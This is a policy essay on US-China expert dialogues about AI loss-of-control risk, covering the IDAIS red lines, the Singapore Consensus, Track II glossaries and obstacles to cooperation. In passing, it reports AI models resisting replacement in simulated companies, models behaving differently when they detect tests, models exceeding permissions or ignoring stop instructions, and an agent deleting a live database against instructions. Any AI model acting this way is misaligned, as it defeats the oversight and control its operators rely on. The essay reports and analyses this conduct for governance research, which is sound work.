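Like the nuclear strategists, researchers who worry about losing control of AI study something that has never happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with American and Chinese contributors, defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might give up control gradually, as AI systems gain influence over companies, culture and governments. Someone might deliberately release a system that pursues its own goals, or a system might undermine its developers' attempts to restrain it. The contributors think current systems are not capable enough for a full loss of control, and they call assessing the risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

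Leaders therefore have no past disaster to learn from. In Adler's account, experts' theories have the most influence in this situation. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in talks with Chinese experts, says he has heard from Beijing that the technology is moving too fast for the Chinese government to keep up. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called this "a really important statement" because Americans had been saying the same about their own government for years.

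Unlike nuclear strategists, AI researchers can test parts of their theory without causing the disaster they fear. They can put an AI model in a simulated company, tell it that a newer model will replace it, and watch what it does. Models have sometimes tried to avoid being replaced. A laboratory in Shanghai can repeat an experiment from California and compare the results, which gives the two countries' scientists something like the shared tests of validity in Haas's definition of an epistemic community. The experiments are imperfect, because some models can now detect tests and may behave differently in them. When the British evaluation company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output included so many remarks about being in a test that Apollo did not regard the results as reliable evidence of the model's goals.

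The network's central causal belief is that a race between the two countries makes an accident more likely. Chinese participants make this argument at home as well as to foreigners. In May 2026 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. This closely resembles McNamara's argument about missile defences. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who represents the Chinese side in the talks Edelman attends, warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Both statements appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

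Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, was among the first to apply Adler's account to AI. In a 2019 article on arms control for military AI, he drew on the nuclear case to argue that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The article appeared four years before AI became a subject for a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, and was about weapons rather than loss of control. The dialogues that have since produced joint texts provide much more evidence for testing the idea.

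### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest parallel to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its four founders are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings, each of which produced a joint statement.

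| Meeting | Main subject | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Risks from advanced AI in general | Coordinated work on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that approaches or exceeds human intelligence | Five red lines, and national registration of the most powerful models |
| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
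| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Compulsory safety testing, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors | Testing before release, shared warnings, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The Beijing statement is the most specific about what AI should never do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets these limits:

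- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
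- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system can do, even if it never does it. A regulator could therefore check compliance before a system's release, and the statement puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also calls for companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and would let companies sell abroad only if their own country's rules met a global standard.

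Two years later, the London statement reported that some AI systems could carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in both languages. Under the Beijing wording, a system that can do this without human help has reached or crossed the red line on cyberattacks. The scientists' supporters can fairly count this as a successful warning, although the red line did not stop anyone from building such systems. Officials who want advice after a shock have good reason to ask people who foresaw it.

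The signatories are academics, company researchers and former officials. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 names for the first statement, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. That is about the size of the epistemic communities Adler and Haas described. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. So did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who directs a Tsinghua institute on AI governance. Anthropic and Chinese developers such as Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun have each had researchers sign at least one statement.

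Only six people signed all four of these statements, and Yao is the only one at a Chinese institution. Several other people signed two or three.

The organisers have also arranged meetings with senior officials. The day after drafting the red lines in Beijing, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This may overstate their support, since the organisers wrote the account and officials are usually polite to distinguished visitors. Still, Soviet and American scientists seldom presented a joint text to a superpower's officials so soon after writing it.

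### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

Singapore's government responded to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris by inviting researchers to a conference that April. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took part in the conference, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The conference produced the first Singapore Consensus, which has 88 signatories from 11 countries and sorts research problems into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

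A second conference in May 2026 led to a new edition, which Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. It had more than 100 contributors, and participants came from 13 countries. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as well as Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, all taking part in an individual capacity. Five of the 14 members of the steering committee work at Chinese institutions. The new edition adds a fourth area on how society can prepare for misuse and accidents that developers fail to prevent.

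The contributors agreed on which problems need research and left AI policy out. Omitting policy makes agreement easier, because two scientists can both want better tests for deception without agreeing on what a government should do with the results. It also makes the text weaker evidence of a shared policy aim than the IDAIS statements. The American and Soviet scientists who met in Moscow in 1967 also agreed only on a list of questions to study. The Singapore list is far longer and is public, so officials who did not attend can use it.

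Its most useful idea for rival governments is the "area of mutual interest", a kind of research or information that competitors can share without losing much. Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but exchange safety information, because a crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general. The contributors suggest that AI companies and governments could similarly share their risk thresholds, the test results that would require a developer to stop or add safeguards.

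The Singapore Consensus is meant to complement the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Bengio chairs the report, and 29 national governments back it. Its 2026 edition names Yao and Zhang among the experts involved, so Chinese scientists helped produce it. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the report in an essay arguing that managing the risks of AI had become a global issue. Adler would recognise this as diffusion through publications, which can influence people who never attend a dialogue.

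Many of the same people produced these texts, though, so the three international documents may reflect the views of a single group. At least eight of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee have also signed an IDAIS statement. The overlap is encouraging for anyone hoping to find an epistemic community, since a group that meets repeatedly in different settings is more likely to develop common beliefs than a new set of delegates each year.

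### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its glossary

The oldest of these channels focuses more narrowly on national security. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held regular Track II talks on AI. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports 14 rounds. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams have met in neutral countries with private foundation funding. They moved online during the pandemic.

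Edelman said the dialogue works "in a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He thinks its purpose is to explore ideas that officials don't have time for and that governments can disown if they turn out badly. Ryan Hass, another American participant, said some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others achieve a lot.

Early on, participants were unsure what the other side meant by basic terms, Brookings (2025) reported. They decided to write parallel glossaries, with each team providing its own definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared in August 2024, and the teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The nine came from a meeting in Munich in February 2025, where the two sides exchanged 20 terms about AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial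 Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

The entry on weapons shows how comparing definitions can reveal differences in scope. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese team defines a weapon as a combat device that directly kills enemy forces, destroys enemy facilities or defends against attack. A broader term, "weapons and equipment", also includes weapon systems and related military technology. The US military's standard definition of a "weapon system" is broader in a different way, covering one or more weapons together with all the equipment, services and people they need to function.

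An AI program that finds targets in drone footage and sends their coordinates to an artillery crew is part of a weapon system by the American definition. By the Chinese definition it is not a weapon, since it does not kill anyone directly, although it probably belongs to "weapons and equipment". If the two governments promised to keep "AI weapons" under human control, Washington might think the promise covered the program while Beijing thought it did not. Either could then accuse the other of cheating when both had kept the promise as they understood it. Ideally, negotiators would discover the difference in definitions before signing.

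Everyday translation causes similar problems. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The English text of the London statement distinguishes "biosafety" (preventing laboratory accidents) from "biosecurity" (preventing theft and deliberate misuse), but the official Chinese translation uses *shengwu anquan* for both. The English text also warns that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, which the translation changes to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These discrepancies do no harm in a declaration by scientists, but similar ones in a treaty could cause years of argument, as the word "components" did in the ABM Treaty.

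A glossary gives the two sides a small amount of common knowledge, though it does not make them agree. Each side learns what the other means and knows that the other has learned this too.

Other American-Chinese dialogues cover AI as part of broader subjects. One on the digital economy met for the eighth time in October 2025 and published agreed recommendations, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

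### Organisations that connect the two countries

Scientists usually have full-time jobs, so somebody else has to raise money, invite people, translate drafts and keep track of earlier agreements. The Safe AI Forum does this for IDAIS. In March 2026 its chief executive, Fynn Heide, took a delegation to Tsinghua for talks with Yao and colleagues a few weeks before the London meeting.

Concordia AI does similar work from the Chinese side. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement and is on the Singapore steering committee, and its staff helped write and organise the 2026 Singapore Consensus. It publishes an English newsletter on Chinese AI safety research and policy, which lets Americans who cannot read Chinese follow the debate there. It also brought together over 20 specialists from more than six countries at a 2024 workshop in Singapore to discuss common methods of safety testing.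 At its forum during the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, Dawn Song of Berkeley joined a discussion with Shao Jing, who leads a safety team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. One speaker at the forum called for clear red lines and for developers to devote a tenth of their research effort to safety, well below the third requested in the IDAIS statement.

In February 2025, several leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which also gave foreign researchers a Chinese counterpart to the West's AI safety institutes. The network, often called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in English, is a loose coalition. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research body. Concordia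 AI's *Special Edition* reports that the network hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety in July 2025.

The optimists value the network's closeness to the state, despite the doubts this raises about its independence. In Evangelista's account of the Soviet Union, Velikhov could get foreign seismologists into Kazakhstan because he was an insider. An independent Soviet scientist with the same idea would probably have failed. At least two people inside a Chinese government research body, Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, have publicly endorsed the call for red lines by signing the IDAIS statement in Shanghai.

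### What co-authorship and policy documents can measure

Scientists who write papers together must agree on methods and results in much more detail than those who sign a declaration. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined who American researchers write AI safety papers with. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country for foreign co-authors and has stayed first since. But a large majority of American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

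The figures show the percentage of American AI safety papers each year that also have an author at an institution in a given country. A paper by researchers in Boston, Beijing and London counts once for China and once for Britain. The count depends on where authors work, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the figures do not cover the years when IDAIS began and the two governments took up the subject.

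Co-authorship is good evidence that American and Chinese researchers accept the same experimental methods and can work together, but much weaker evidence that they share views about loss of control. A paper on making image recognition more reliable may count as AI safety research even if nobody who wrote it has ever thought about AI escaping human control. American and Soviet physicists had a common science but collaborated much less routinely, and they rarely published together on the subject they were trying to persuade their governments about.

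Another way to look for common ground is to compare what governments and companies in the two countries write for domestic readers. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, read 44 such documents line by line in their original languages. They excluded international declarations, in which diplomats may borrow each other's vocabulary. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on some practical matters, such as telling users how an AI system works.

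This result is encouraging but has limits. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before President Trump revoked the American executive order that supplied many of the quotations. Two authors judged the degree of overlap by discussion and did not formally measure how often their independent judgments agreed. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which has a stake in finding subjects for dialogue. Still, the documents show that the common concerns of the Americans and Chinese who attend dialogues have some basis.

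### How closely the network fits Haas's definition

On paper, the people who sign the IDAIS statements meet Haas's definition better than the American arms controllers did. They share the value of putting the prevention of a catastrophe ahead of winning a technological race. They share causal beliefs about what reckless competition and deceptive AI could lead to. Their policy project consists of the red lines and the means to verify them. Their tests of validity are the least developed of the four elements, because researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure a dangerous capability or what result should stop a release.

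Unlike Adler's experts, they also began as a transnational group. In Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists wrote the red lines together. A Chinese official who hears about the red lines from Yao or Xue, two of their drafters, has less reason to suspect an American trick than Kosygin had when McNamara lectured him at lunch.

The network does fairly well by Cross's measures of cohesion. Its leading members went through similar training and very competitive selection, and they read the same journals and attend the same conferences. Some have worked on both sides. Chinese AI researchers also have a history with an American company that Soviet physicists lacked. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing trained many of the people who later built China's AI industry, and in 2015 a team there invented a method, since adopted worldwide, for training very deep neural networks.

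### Why a government might share safety research with a rival

The optimists argue that the United States and China would each gain from the other's safety, even if each cared only about itself, because the harm from an AI accident or an engineered disease would cross borders. They do not expect the two governments to trust each other.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that country B's developers will cause an accident that also harms country A, and A would value avoiding it at 100 points. A has a safety technique that would halve the risk. Giving it to B is worth 2 points to A, because it lowers the chance of a 100-point loss by 2 percentage points. If A would lose only 1 point of competitive advantage by sharing, it should share. A can do this without trusting B's intentions, as long as it expects B to want to avoid the accident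 and therefore use the technique. In the earlier example of missile defence, by contrast, each side's best choice depended on a guess about what the other would do.

If the technique also makes B's products much better and A loses 3 points by sharing it, A should keep it. Bucknall and colleagues give the real example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which improves both safety and performance. They also warn that joint work might reveal secrets or let one side hide a flaw in software that both will use. The case for sharing therefore depends on the kind of research. They concluded that common protocols and verification methods were among the most suitable subjects for joint work.

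Terrorists and criminals are the easiest shared concern for the two governments to discuss, because neither has to accuse the other of anything. But tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon involve the sort of information that governments keep secret. The London statement addresses this by calling on the leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, to develop their own capacity to run such tests. Each country would check its own models for a danger both recognise, without having to show the other its most sensitive results.

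On verification, the optimists' case comes closest to the best Cold War precedents. Casper and Mindermann describe research on computer hardware that could let a company or a state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its trade secrets. If that works, scientists could give governments a way to show their rivals that they are complying, as the seismologists did for nuclear testing in Kazakhstan.

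## The case that they cannot, and the replies

A joint statement is weak evidence that experts in general agree, because organisers choose who takes part. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advise organisers to invite people who are keen to improve AI safety and will engage constructively. That is good advice for a productive meeting, but other experts may not agree with the people chosen this way.

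Sceptics can therefore accept that the IDAIS signatories resemble an epistemic community and still doubt that American and Chinese experts in general share what Haas's definition requires. They also have reasons to think employers, governments and rival experts would obstruct even a united group.

### Shared values

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by scientists and officials, including people in both the United States and China who worried about AI escaping human control. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the founders of IDAIS, compared AI to nuclear technology and said that humanity might have done better never to discover uranium.

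Their collection also shows a difference in what counts as a security risk. Requirements issued by a Chinese national standards committee warn about models that can deceive people or copy themselves, but they also list content that incites "the subversion of state power" among the main security risks. The same technique can address both concerns, so an American who shows Chinese colleagues how to make a model refuse to help with a bioweapon may also be showing them how to make it refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square.

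This does not disqualify the network, since the only shared values Haas requires are ones that give members a reason to act on the problem. American and Soviet physicists never agreed about communism. But their cooperation had fewer side effects of this kind, because a seismometer near Semipalatinsk could not be used for censorship.

### Causal beliefs about loss of control

No published survey appears to have asked comparable groups of American and Chinese experts the same questions about loss of control. Wasil and Durgin's work cannot substitute for one, because they deliberately looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks and did not try to measure how common such views were.

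Surveys that do not compare the two countries show a divided field. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they clustered into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger international study with 272 participants, experts chose from 24 kinds of risk the three that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose them, and 21.6 percent chose dangerous capabilities.

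Researchers' views divide partly by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at leading companies said their managers encouraged them to discuss it. Academics were more sceptical, and one said raising it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample probably leans towards researchers who are interested in the subject.

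The evidence on China is thinner. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China did not think an intelligence explosion possible, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". The interviewers call their international comparisons speculative. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm. But students are not experts, and an optimist about AI can also fear a small chance of disaster.

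Most of these answers predate the incidents of 2026, when AI models left their test environments and affected real systems. A more recent Chinese-led assessment, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), cites those incidents. It warns that there is no rigorous scientific guarantee that a superintelligent system would remain controllable, and recommends caution until developers can show that it would. Yet it ranks fraud, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing dangers, and says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not well enough understood. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had also acknowledged that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. So there is good evidence that experts in the field disagree, but little evidence that they are divided by which of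 the two countries they come from.

Experts may also mean different things by "loss of control". The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term and generally treats it as the opposite of control, so any shortfall in control counts. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a company's live database after the user had told it to pause changes. That could be a loss of control in the Chinese usage, but it was not one under the Singapore definition, because people could still switch the agent off. Two governments that promised to report every loss of control but used these different definitions would report very different numbers of incidents.

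Critics have long objected that experts disagree among themselves. Cold War experience weakens this objection, since American arms controllers were divided into factions and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. But the arms controllers and their opponents agreed about what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city. AI researchers still disagree about whether the central danger is real, which makes it easier for an official to find a distinguished expert who thinks nothing needs to be done.

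Some American participants also seem to think that their Chinese counterparts need persuading. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write that they "made the American case" on loss of control during a visit to China two weeks before the May summit. They sound more like Jack Ruina at Udaipur than like members of a group that already shares the belief.

### Tests of validity and access to data

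Chinese and Western researchers accept much of the same evidence. The World Internet Conference's writing group, all from Chinese institutions, relied on cyberattack tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's experiments set in fictional companies, and measurements by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It also used tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, in which some models exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop.

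Chinese and Western developers have been less alike in how they test their own models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese developers acknowledged the Western practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was an exception, with evaluations closer to American ones.

Access to data is a bigger problem than agreement on methods. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scientists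 in Beijing or at Google therefore cannot check whether METR chose the right ones.

Secrecy is only partial. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR said that, apart from exceptions it marked, no additional redactions mattered to its conclusions. Outside evaluators can therefore learn a good deal about several competitors at once. But a Chinese official reading the result has to trust an American organisation, much as a Soviet official in the 1960s had to trust an American strategist or find a Soviet expert who could redo the calculation.

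Soviet experts had a better chance of reproducing a rival's analysis than AI experts do now. Physicists could estimate how many missiles would survive an attack from rough public figures, and instruments in other countries could detect the shock from a nuclear test as it traveled through rock. An unreleased AI model gives off no such signal. The problem may get worse, since 17 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments increasingly to keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. The Cold War cases do not answer this objection, because governments held those secrets and could decide to trade them, while much of the evidence about AI belongs to companies.

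### A common policy aim

The red lines give the signatories a policy project, but other researchers are split over whether red lines are a good idea. One interviewee told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. Suppose a rule forbids any model that scores above 80 percent on a test of AI research skills. Inspectors can check that easily, but a model that scores 79 percent may be dangerous and one that scores 81 percent may be harmless. A rule against "dangerous self-improvement" avoids this problem, but people would argue about what it means.

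The Beijing statement's wording has a gap, because it allows AI to improve itself if humans explicitly approve and help. A company that deliberately uses AI to build its next model has given its approval, so it may comply with the statement while doing what many of the researchers fear most.

Almost all the interviewed researchers did favour transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. These are more modest than the red lines, but both a worried company researcher and a sceptical professor can support them.

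The four features fit the signatories fairly well, although tests of validity are the weakest match. They do not fit AI researchers as a whole. The signatories could still be an epistemic community, because the communities Adler and Haas studied were small and never included an entire profession. But because the wider field does not share these features, officials can easily find other experts to listen to.

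### State ties and company employers

Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to government than American participants, because the Chinese state has more political influence over its universities and companies. Their example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives money from the central and city governments and in 2023 was also a leading developer of AI models. Such ties may limit what participants can say, and they affect how foreigners interpret it.

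The usual reply is that the Communist Party supervised Soviet delegates too, and some of them still argued with their government. State ties can also help experts' ideas reach leaders. In the earlier invented example, Washington saw an 80 percent chance that foreign experts meant what they said and a 75 percent chance that their leaders would follow them, or 60 percent overall. Closer ties might lower the first figure to 70 percent and raise the second to 90, making the overall chance 63 percent. If they lowered the first to 60 percent, with the second still at 90, the overall chance would be 54 percent. So the ties can make a dialogue more or less useful, depending on how much they reduce candour.

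There is some evidence of candour. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre criticises Washington's sanctions and export controls, as one would expect, but also complains that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new official talks.

American researchers also have conflicts of interest, because many work for companies that would gain or lose from the rules they recommend. A leading company may favor expensive safety tests that a newcomer cannot afford, and one that has fallen behind may favor a pause. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed experts who feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Benjamin Wilson makes a similar complaint about the arms controllers, who advised on weapons they were helping to develop.

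Commercial competition is another obstacle, one the arms controllers did not face. Anthropic's redactions were meant to keep information from other developers in general, including those a few miles away. A researcher who may not tell a friend at OpenAI how a safety test works is very unlikely to be allowed to tell a professor in Shanghai.

### What safety research could give away

Sharing safety research can also help a rival build stronger AI. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of four possible areas of cooperation. They rated the risks using their own judgement, and several of them, including Yoshua Bengio, are active in the dialogues.

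| Area | Speeds up AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

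Verification means confirming a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, so it reveals less than an open-ended inspection. The Open Skies Treaty set a similar limit by letting countries photograph each other's territory from the air only with cameras of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre may still learn about its security systems, and one side may build a hidden flaw into the shared verification method so that it can fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the method's code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

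Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or the steps to take when a model fails a safety test. They are the safest area because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The main risk is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

Infrastructure covers shared software and computers. A jointly owned computing centre could run large safety experiments, but a partner could tamper with it or use it to train a dangerous model. Simple testing software carries much less risk.

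To find the upper limit of what a model can do, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and the techniques they use can help developers. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks may also require secret knowledge, unlike tests for biased or false answers.

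Bucknall and colleagues rank verification and protocols best, but they do not think countries should avoid the other two areas. The ranking gives reason for hope about an agreement that both sides can check, but less about the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks, which depend on the most sensitive kind of evaluation.

Cold War experience partly addresses the worry about leaks. The United States could share the basic design of its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safety methods may be just as easy to separate from the systems they protect. Others make a model both safer and more capable, and the Cold War offers few parallels for such methods.

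Discussing AI risk may itself do harm, because a researcher who argues that AI could cause a catastrophe usually has to argue that it could become extremely powerful. Guest and colleagues had repeatedly seen people respond by becoming more interested in having their own side build it. The Pugwash conferences carried less of this risk because people already knew that hydrogen bombs were powerful.

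### Experts who see China as the danger

Some people in Washington think China is the greatest AI safety risk. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, described their case in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in 2026. They argue that Beijing has little reason to concede anything in talks and may use long negotiations to prevent change. They point to slow enforcement of earlier promises on trade and hacking, and accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. They also object to China releasing powerful models for anyone to download for free.

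Security officials in both countries have found reasons to distrust the other country's products. Xiao writes that Washington has considered extra reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

The arms controllers also faced rival experts, Wohlstetter and Nitze, and still helped to get a treaty. They did not have to persuade everyone, since Laird and Packard at the Pentagon supported strict limits for their own reasons. Kimmel similarly answers the hawks without asking them to trust China. He thinks governments should leave export controls to the existing economic talks, accept that they will never agree about censorship, and discuss the dangers that threaten both countries.

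The hawks have one argument that is stronger than its Cold War equivalent. Arms controllers could argue that a lead in missiles was useless against a rival able to retaliate, but it is much harder to show that a lead in AI would be useless. One of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues feared a "winner-take-all" race, in which the first to automate AI research gains permanent control of the technology's future. A government that believes this has a reason to race whatever its rival does, and reassurance from Chinese scientists will not remove that reason. To persuade it, safety researchers would have to show that the winner might lose control of what it had built, and experts disagree more about this causal belief than about any other.

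Researchers who attend dialogues also risk their standing with such officials. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see meetings with an adversary as illegitimate, a problem some Pugwash participants faced. They suggest inviting people from third countries and people with varied opinions of China. But many of the leading AI experts outside the two countries come from American allies, so inviting them can make a meeting look tilted against China.

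### Doubts from former negotiators and a view from Tsinghua

Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six participants in Track II work on AI safety, to rate twelve topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The former officials thought meaningful progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The sample was very small, and Kimmel knew the thirteen people or reached them through referrals. Still, one would expect this gap if dialogue participants mostly see the technical problem and negotiators remember how earlier talks ended.

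During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the American defence secretary tried to use an emergency telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, but neither trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. Kimmel expects similar trouble with AI. When President Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that it should not harm its users, or that foreigners should not be able to control China's technology.

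Kimmel also thinks China does not want to negotiate from behind. It seems to be trying to catch up in nuclear weapons before it discusses limits on them, and may do the same in AI. The Cold War record strengthens this objection, since Moscow accepted limits only after reaching rough equality.

Xiao is more hopeful but sees much the same difficulty. She argues that the obstacles to cooperation are "less technical than political", because scientists in IDAIS and the Track II dialogues are already discussing many of the technical questions. She calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about the risks but governments have the power to act. She also reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and wants them to be able to meet without fearing trouble with future travel.

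If Xiao is right, another joint statement will not help much. Her practical suggestions are mostly for governments, which could name officials to contact in an AI emergency and avoid announcing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a way around much of this. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He instead recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does.

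The two governments would still talk, mainly to learn from each other. Americans could explain how they test whether models can design pathogens or evade human control, and Chinese officials could explain how they register and test models. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. If a technical exchange looked too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

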